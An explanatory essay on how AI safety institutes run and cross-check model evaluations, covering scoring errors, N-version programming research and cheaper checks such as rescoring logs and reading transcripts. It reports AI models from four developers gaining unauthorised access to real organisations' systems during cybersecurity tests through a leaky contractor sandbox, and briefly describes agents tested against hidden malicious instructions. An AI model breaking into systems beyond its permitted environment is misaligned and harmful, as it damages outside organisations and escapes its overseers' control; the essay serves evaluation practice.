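The first exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason before answering. They used two frameworks, Inspect and Moonshot. Korea AISI lists Inspect as Britain's tool and Moonshot as Singapore's, but neither source identifies the framework the American institute used.

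Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The institutes then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their code extracted answers from the model's output in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they debugged the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

A score of 89.9% is believable, so Singapore's institute might not have questioned it without the other two results. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original code and settings, they would probably have agreed on about 90%.

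Singapore could also have found the problem alone. The repair removed about three in five of the original failures (6.3 of 10.1 points), so anyone who read ten of the original failures would almost certainly have seen correct answers that the code had misread, or reasoning that stopped halfway.

The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. The published margins, 0.6 and 0.5 points, appear to be standard errors, which would make the gap about twice the standard error of the difference. Chance could explain the gap, but so could the use of different worked examples. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, and their scores ended up only 0.2 points apart.

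The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model's F1 score was 73.3. Singapore's institute added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute let the model reason before answering, spent time improving detailed instructions, and got 82.7.

All of these scores are valid. The highest is the best evidence of what the model can do, while the lowest may be closer to what a casual user would get. The network therefore reported the range of scores along with the prompting choices behind them.

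### Agreeing on the setup beforehand

The network settled more of these choices in advance for its second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) covers two sets of tests, one on cybersecurity and one on languages.

After discussion with the other members, the British institute ran the cybersecurity tests in Inspect. It gave Mistral Large ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 100 messages. The tasks came from Cybench and a French benchmark, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The network reported that agreeing on the prompts had sped up the review, and concluded that consistent infrastructure makes joint testing more efficient. It does, but there was also less work because one institute ran all the cybersecurity tests. Without a second set of scores, the network could not discover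 a parsing error like Singapore's by comparing results.

The language tests had more built-in checks. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Moonshot, using prompts in ten languages about matters such as privacy and violent crime. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same data and settings but a slightly different inference environment (the hardware and software that run the model). Repeating a test this way can reveal a badly configured server but probably not a bad translation, because both runs use the same translation.

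Each member also had people grade responses in languages they knew. These people found that the grading model made mistakes, particularly in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A second framework that used the same grading model would probably have repeated those mistakes, so native speakers were more useful here than separate software would have been.

### Fraud and leaks in the agent exercise

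The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant. The aim was to learn how to test agents, so the models are anonymous and the scores matter less than the factors that changed them.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran two models as agents in Moonshot, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. Human annotators from the participating countries and two other models graded the transcripts. After feedback on the previous exercise, Singapore kept the grades given by models off the annotators' main sheet so that the annotators would form their own opinions.

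One grading model's verdicts differed from the human graders' on about 23% of tasks on average, and the other's on about 28%. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the humans. They sometimes misjudged the task itself, for example by treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

France found a weakness in the grading prompt that may have contributed to such errors. The prompt asked the grading model to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. France wrote a version without that question and tried it on a model it hosted itself. If every institute had just run the agreed prompt, their scores could have matched without anyone questioning it.

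Translation could distort the results in either direction. Some translators changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed, which could make the tool fail. On an ordinary task, this counted against the agent. But if a task contained a hidden malicious instruction, a broken tool could stop the attack and earn the agent a pass. Canada's team found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the models were less able to carry out the instructions in Farsi, and expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

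### Fixed and varied settings in the cybersecurity tests

Britain led the cybersecurity part. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and the InterCode challenges. They apparently used Inspect, since the British institute suggested code to translate the models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's format. They started from a common baseline and then varied the settings.

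| Setting | Common baseline | Variations | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high temperatures; Model F changed little |
| Attempts per task | 10 | Smaller numbers, calculated from the same runs | Uncertainty fell up to about five attempts, then levelled off |
| Token limit | 2.5 million | 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Prompt | Standard instructions | Two versions with more guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
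| Tools | Command line and Python | One of the two removed | No significant effect, though the agents used many more tokens |

The temperature result shows how hard it is to hold everything fixed. Two other settings also control how random a model's answers are, and these differed between the models. Model F's were more restrictive, which may be why changing the temperature hardly affected it.

Seah and colleagues also swap the two models in their key findings, where they report that Model F gets worse. The same swap appears in UK AISI's summary of the work, *International joint testing exercise*. The detailed results and the statistical analysis both indicate that Model E gets worse. The error does little harm because the models are anonymous, but it got into both documents even though six network members worked on this part of the exercise.

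Results also varied a great deal between attempts at the same task. Model E passed some attempts and failed others on 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks, and Model F did so on 45.

Seah and colleagues warn that the token result may not apply to stronger models. The British institute's later tests with 50 million tokens support this warning, since 2.5 million was far too few for its best models.

All three institutes were also exposed to the same faults in the tasks. One InterCode prompt told the agent to read "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On another task, the agent couldn't download a file that people could open in an ordinary browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The problems may not have caused those failures, since the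 agents could often work around them.

The testers' version of Cybench and its agents came from CAISI, the American institute, although the United States wasn't a listed participant. CAISI may have based it on the public version in Inspect Evals. If so, any uncorrected fault in the public version would have affected the British, European and Australian testers alike.

The main results compare models and settings, not institutes, so they don't show how closely the three institutes' baseline scores agreed. That comparison would have been the best evidence about differences between their machines.

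### How many institutes ran the models

A joint exercise can include fewer separate tests than its list of participants suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what all ten members did in the three published exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya annotated responses in the second exercise and designed tasks in the third, but there is no record of it running a model in either.

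Adan and colleagues distinguish control over an evaluation's content, such as its tasks and languages, from control over its rules, such as the metrics and automated scorers. Kenya had some control over the content. Its researchers could notice a bad Kiswahili translation or an unrealistic fraud task that Singapore would have missed, but someone else had chosen the scorer.

### British and American tests before release

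The British and American institutes have also tested models together before release, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. Missing a capability matters more in these tests than in the network's exercises, because the developer still has to decide how to release the model.

According to the business magazine Raconteur, the British institute found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research. It also found o1 roughly comparable overall to GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, but worse at general reasoning and coding, and with problems with reliability and tools that GPT-4o didn't have.

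A second institute's test could help explain a result like that. If o1 had also struggled with tools in a separately built American scaffold, the weakness would probably have been in the model, but if it had worked normally there, the British setup would have been the more likely cause. Raconteur doesn't give the American results or name the software that either institute used, so it's unclear from its account whether the second test provided this kind of evidence.

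Raconteur also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly objected to the lack of standardisation between the two institutes. It doesn't quote either company, so it isn't clear whether they want the same tasks, the same settings or just the same style of report.

The complaint is reasonable in any of these forms. A developer that receives two different scores for one model needs to know whether the model or the tests caused the difference. It may also have to help both institutes connect to the model and answer similar questions twice. But if the institutes had standardised everything before the GSM8K test, their scores could have matched with the error still in place. They learned from the disagreement because they were willing to exchange code and logs, and if they had left the two scores unexplained, they would have learned much less and developers would have had good reason to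 complain.

In the agent exercise, everyone started from a common baseline and then changed something, which is a workable compromise. It gives developers a comparable figure and shows how much that figure depends on the settings. But it doesn't test the framework unless somebody also runs the baseline in a different framework.

### Official guidance on settings

The network has since published advice on these choices. Under its agreed principles from February 2026, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should fit their settings to the purpose of the test and report their methods so that others can repeat it. Members did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

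In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. Under this guidance, evaluators should always keep the scoring comparable. They can vary prompts and other settings between models when they want to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another.

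This division makes sense for elicitation, but it carries more risk of shared errors. Part of the GSM8K discrepancy came from the code that read the answers, which the guidance would have institutes share. The guidance also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which could have caught the problem. An institute that adopts a common scorer but skips this check gets comparable scores without protection against the scorer's errors.

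Under the guidance, evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings. They should also justify their choice of temperature, and note what they changed while improving a prompt and how the changes affected the results. With records like these, two institutes could find the cause of a disagreement even if they had used different settings.

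Evaluators should tune a prompt on one part of the data and report results on another, so that the prompt isn't tailored to the test. The guidance suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but it calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items matters more. On Cybench, which has only 40 tasks, this split would leave 8 to 12 tasks for the final score, so a single task would move the score by 8 to 12 points.

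The network recommends testing frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot because they reduce the risk of mistakes in home-made code and make results easier to repeat. It also tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's figures or other published ones and to investigate substantial differences, but it doesn't suggest running the same test in both frameworks.

The guidance does not cover agent tests, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network intends to agree on further practices, particularly for agents. The same article describes a Canadian proposal that evaluators publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as data on cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Institutes might therefore exchange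 full logs from tests of the most dangerous capabilities, while outsiders see only part of the evidence.

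## What a second, separately built tool would catch

Engineers who write software for aircraft and railways faced a similar problem decades before AI evaluators did. If two teams write the same program separately, a computer can run both and compare the outputs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways also used two programs to control its signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the outputs differed. Comparing outputs catches a mistake in one program, but not a mistake that gives both the same wrong output.

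Advocates of this method, called N-version programming, often assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Some proposed testing two programs against each other and treating an output as correct whenever they agreed. Two safety institutes make much the same assumption if they treat matching scores as confirmation.

### Separately written programs that failed together

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The program had to check 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle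 of a given size, and produce 241 results.

Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for every program, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had gone through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input was wrong.

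Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The calculation uses each program's own failure rate to find the chance that none or exactly one fails on an input, then subtracts that from one to get the chance of a joint failure.

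About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so copying is an unlikely explanation.

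Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and some of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the program was too small, that the students had worked casually and tested too little, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, at least where the critics had published failure rates. A student with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none had written programs with faults that caused failures on the same inputs. A NASA group that included one of the critics used 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

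The reply comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss. The objection about size is stronger. The longest program had about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other software. An evaluation framework is larger and has many more parts that can interact badly, so we can't assume that two frameworks would show the same tenfold excess of joint failures.

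Separate programs still helped a lot, but much less than they would have if they had failed independently. According to the reply, a majority vote among three of the programs failed about 0.004% of the time, compared with 0.07% for a single program. The failure counts imply that a vote among three independent programs would have failed only about 0.0001% of the time.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used five agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead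 of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

A vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program had contributed more than half of the original average, and a vote can easily overrule a single bad program. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419, so nearly all of them probably contained two programs that shared a fault and outvoted the third.

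Coding agents have made it much easier to write a second evaluation framework than it was when Apollo Research gave up its own. But if the builders of two frameworks use the same models to write the code, both frameworks may contain the same mistakes, even if neither team copies the other's code.

### Why some inputs make separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically how programs can fail together even if their programmers never meet. Imagine everyone who might write a program to a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. If θ is 0.3 for some input, two programmers chosen at random will both fail on it with a probability of 0.3², or 9%. Averaging over all inputs gives

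P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the square of the average failure rate, which is how often both tools would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. The joint failure rate equals the first term only if every input is equally difficult.

In an invented example, different programmers write scorers for the same test. Plain answers make up 80% of the total, and 5% of scorers misread any given one. The other 20% have unusual formatting, and 30% of scorers misread any given one. The average error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, so if errors were independent, two scorers would both misread 10% × 10% = 1% of answers. On average, they both misread 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 2%, because both are more likely to misread the answers with unusual formatting.

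The formula assumes that both programmers come from the same population. Ron and colleagues cite Littlewood and Miller's argument that different development methods may do better. If two methods have trouble with different inputs, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. A person who reads answers and a program that searches them for a pattern probably differ more in this way than two such programs do.

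Debugging separate programs makes each one more reliable, but it can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. Something similar could happen when people adjust one evaluation framework until it reproduces another's scores, as volunteers did with EleutherAI's version of MMLU. They may remove real errors along with differences that would have exposed other errors.

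Comparison is also less useful for scorers than for the interceptor programs. Each interceptor program produces 241 results per input, so two of them can fail on the same input in different ways, and a comparison would show the difference. A pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong in only one way, so two scorers that misgrade the same attempt always agree, and a comparison would miss the error.

### How a shared fault weakens a second test

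Suppose that a model has a dangerous capability and that each of two tests has a 10% chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each test's misses come from one shared fault, such as a scorer that rejects correct answers. The chance that both miss is then

c + (1 − c)q²

where c is the chance that the shared fault makes both tests miss, and q is the chance that a test misses for a reason of its own when the shared fault hasn't already made it miss. Here c is 5%. Each test must still miss 10% of the time overall, so c + (1 − c)q = 0.10, which makes q about 5.3%. The chance that both miss is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%. (This equals q because the shared fault causes exactly half of the misses. With any other share above zero, the two numbers would differ.)

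All these inputs are invented, and nobody has measured c for a real pair of evaluation frameworks. The table shows how the result changes if the shared fault causes more or fewer of the misses, with each test still missing 10% overall.

| Share of misses from the shared fault | Both of two tests miss | All of three tests miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
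| 90% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

When half of the misses come from the shared fault, adding a third test with the same fault reduces the joint miss rate only from 5.3% to 5.0%. Repairing the fault in the first two tests would reduce it to about 0.3%. Testers who suspect that a shared scorer is faulty would therefore do better to check it than to recruit another organisation that uses it.

The same numbers show roughly how much a second result adds to the first. Suppose that 20% of new models have the dangerous capability and that the tests never give a false alarm. After one test finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to 2.4%. A second, independent test that finds nothing lowers it to about 0.25%. If the shared fault causes half the misses, the second test lowers it only to 1.3%. The second test is still useful, but a reader who assumed independence would underestimate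 the remaining risk by a factor of about five.

### What the existing alternatives share with Inspect

Testers who want a second framework don't have to write one. The existing alternatives differ in how much they would share with a test in Inspect:

- EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness and Stanford's HELM have their own code for writing prompts and reading answers, so they can disagree sharply with another framework, as they did with each other on MMLU. They would still share a benchmark's questions and reference answers.
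- Harbor can run agents in sandboxes, so it suits capture-the-flag challenges and programming tasks. But if a port in Harbor and another in Inspect both use the benchmark's original scoring code, a fault in that code affects both.
- A developer's in-house software may be the most separate of all, but outsiders usually can't tell. The company may have copied a public scorer, as the American institute apparently copied the public version of Cybench.

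Any of these frameworks can also use the same grading model as Inspect. *Position* argues that three ratings by models from the same family are not independent evidence, because the models have similar training data and biases. If two frameworks send the same answers to the same grader with the same instructions, comparing their results can show that one of them misread a grade, but probably not that the grader was too lenient.

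A second framework could also use the same agent scaffold as the first. For example, testers can run Claude Code in Harbor and, through an extension, in Inspect. Using the same scaffold makes it easier to isolate the framework's effect on the score, but any limit in Claude Code would hold the model back in both. A tester who wants to check how well a test elicits the model's abilities needs a different scaffold, which may not require a second framework.

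Agreement between frameworks can be useful when the first result looks like a bug. The builders of the framework in *Position* noticed that scores repeatedly stopped at 90.5% of the best known result, and suspected their own software. The cause was the model, which kept choosing the same component for its solution. If a second framework had produced the same ceiling, they would have had good reason to look at the model sooner.

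### One contractor behind incidents at four companies

A fault can also be in the environment where the tests run. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August and Meta on 5 August. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May.

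Irregular, a contractor that tests models' hacking skills, was involved in all four companies' tests. In August it linked Meta's incident to Anthropic's, and in September it confirmed that all four companies had the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left a connection to the public internet. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face was separate.

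Constantin argues that the incidents four companies announced separately over seven weeks were largely one problem at one supplier. The separate announcements made it easy to see the incidents as independent evidence that developers were losing control of their models. Four incidents with one cause are weaker evidence of a general trend than four with different causes, although the damage to the outside organisations was no less real.

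In August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's confirmation came six weeks later. When several testers depend on one supplier, the supplier may be the only one that knows how far a fault has spread. A contract could require the supplier to tell every client about a fault promptly.

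A second evaluation framework probably wouldn't have prevented these incidents if it had run in the same environment. A second contractor with its own machines would have had a better chance. A much easier precaution is to try to reach an outside address from the sandbox before the model starts, and cancel the test if the connection works.

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Comparing scores might not have revealed them, because a model that attacks a real website by mistake can look like one that just failed the exercise.

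### What a second framework costs

Two frameworks need two sets of maintainers, or one set that divides its time. Inspect Evals was already short of staff in 2025. If a second collection had drawn on the same people and money, both might have become less reliable.

A second tool would also make results somewhat harder to compare. If a model scores 60% in one framework and 68% in the other, testers won't know which score to compare with last year's until somebody finds out why they differ. A developer under pressure to release the model might prefer whichever score makes it look safer. Choosing the main framework before the test would remove this temptation, and publishing both scores would let readers see the disagreement.

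New software also has new bugs. The framework that recorded every failed script as a success did so because a default setting in one of its two programming languages hid the verdict calculated by code in the other. The builders also changed the format of their results 13 times in five weeks, because they kept finding that they needed information the old format lacked. They warn that without version numbers, a script can compare scores from incompatible formats without warning.

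An unreliable second framework can still be worth having. Suppose it misses the dangerous capability 30% of the time instead of 10%, and the shared fault still accounts for 5 percentage points. Both frameworks then miss the capability about 6.3% of the time, compared with 10% for the first alone. But this works only if people investigate every disagreement. If they get used to blaming the new framework, they may ignore it when it is right.

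Knight and Leveson thought that few projects could afford to duplicate a whole system, and expected engineers to duplicate only the most critical functions. In an evaluation, the scorer is a good function to duplicate because it is usually much smaller than the rest of the framework, and people can rerun it without running the model again.

### Cheaper ways to find the same errors

Testers can use the logs they already have to find many of the errors a second framework would catch. The table compares a full second run with three ways of doing this.

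| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring saved logs with separate code | Misread answers, missing grades, a wrong denominator | Wrong reference answers, weak elicitation |
| Planting known errors | Scorers that accept wrong answers or reject right ones | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Reading transcripts | Refusals, broken tools, unclear tasks, cheating | Anything the log doesn't record |
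| Running the tasks in a second framework | Faults in the first framework's code and settings | Faults in shared tasks, graders or scaffolds |

Rescoring probably gives the most benefit for the effort. Liu's audit of agent leaderboards found missing grades and doubled costs without running any agents. Whoever writes the second scorer should work from the task's description without looking at the original code, so that they don't copy its assumptions. They should also recalculate the denominator from the list of attempts, because a scorer that receives only the graded attempts can't show that others are missing.

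Knight and Leveson's results suggest that two scorers will still misread some of the same answers. Someone should therefore read a random sample of the attempts the scorers agree on, as well as the ones they disagree on. If 2% of the agreed verdicts are wrong, a reader who checks 150 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

A tester can plant errors to see whether a check works at all. For example, they can give the scorer a correct answer in bold, a wrong answer that contains the right word, an empty answer, and the output of an agent that did nothing. Chen's checks are a more systematic version of this, and they detected most of the faults inserted into scorers.

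Testers can also plant errors to estimate roughly how many real ones remain. Suppose a tester plants 20 errors in a set of tasks, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 6 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found three quarters of the real errors, so there were about 8 and about 2 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because people tend to plant errors they can easily imagine. In the 1986 experiment, the faults that several programs shared were generally more obscure than the others.

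### What transcripts can reveal

Reading transcripts can reveal errors that would remain if testers switched frameworks. UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each attempted 71 capture-the-flag challenges ten times. It ran the tests in Inspect with a ReAct scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

The researchers first read a selection of failed attempts, then used simple counts, keyword searches and a language model to look for the same patterns in the rest. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In those, 95% of B4's messages were some version of a refusal, which it typically entered into the tool for submitting flags. B4 used that tool about 60,000 times across its 710 attempts.

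The pass rate had counted these refusals as ordinary failures. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted. A second framework might have given B4 the same low score, particularly if the wording of the tasks caused the refusals, and the matching results would have seemed to confirm that the model lacked the skill.

Three other models often stopped partway through a task and asked for help or gave the user instructions. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to high. The scaffold or settings may have been holding the models back in both cases. Testers can't confirm this from the transcripts alone, so the next step would be to change the prompt or settings and rerun some of the tasks.

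UK AISI's review had no strict procedure for choosing which transcripts to read or for recording what the readers found. The language model checked only some of the transcripts and read one message at a time, so it could miss problems visible only across several messages. The researchers did not fully check the model's labels before presenting them.

Newer tools deal with some of these problems. Transect, which UK AISI researchers built on top of Inspect Scout, arranges a long run on a timeline. The timeline shows the agent's actions, token use and any subagents' work, along with labels a language model has given each stage. A reviewer can click from a label to the messages behind it, which makes wrong labels easier to notice.

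*Transect* examines an AI research task that used almost 13 million tokens. The agents spent most of their effort on practical work and on writing a paper, and showed little sign of a sustained attempt to develop hypotheses. A score for their finished paper might not have shown this. But *Transect* also warns that language models give human analysts a lot of freedom in interpreting a transcript. Two teams that choose different labels or judge models could reach different conclusions about the same run. The tool lets teams save their choices in a file that others can reuse, which makes an analysis easier to repeat but could also spread one team's blind spots.

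Inspect, Inspect Scout and Transect belong to the same family of tools, which makes them convenient to use together but means Scout and Transect aren't a fully separate check on Inspect. If a fault in Inspect keeps a message out of the log, neither tool can recover it. To check for such a fault, a tester could have a scripted agent send a known series of messages and commands, record them outside Inspect, and compare that record with Inspect's log.
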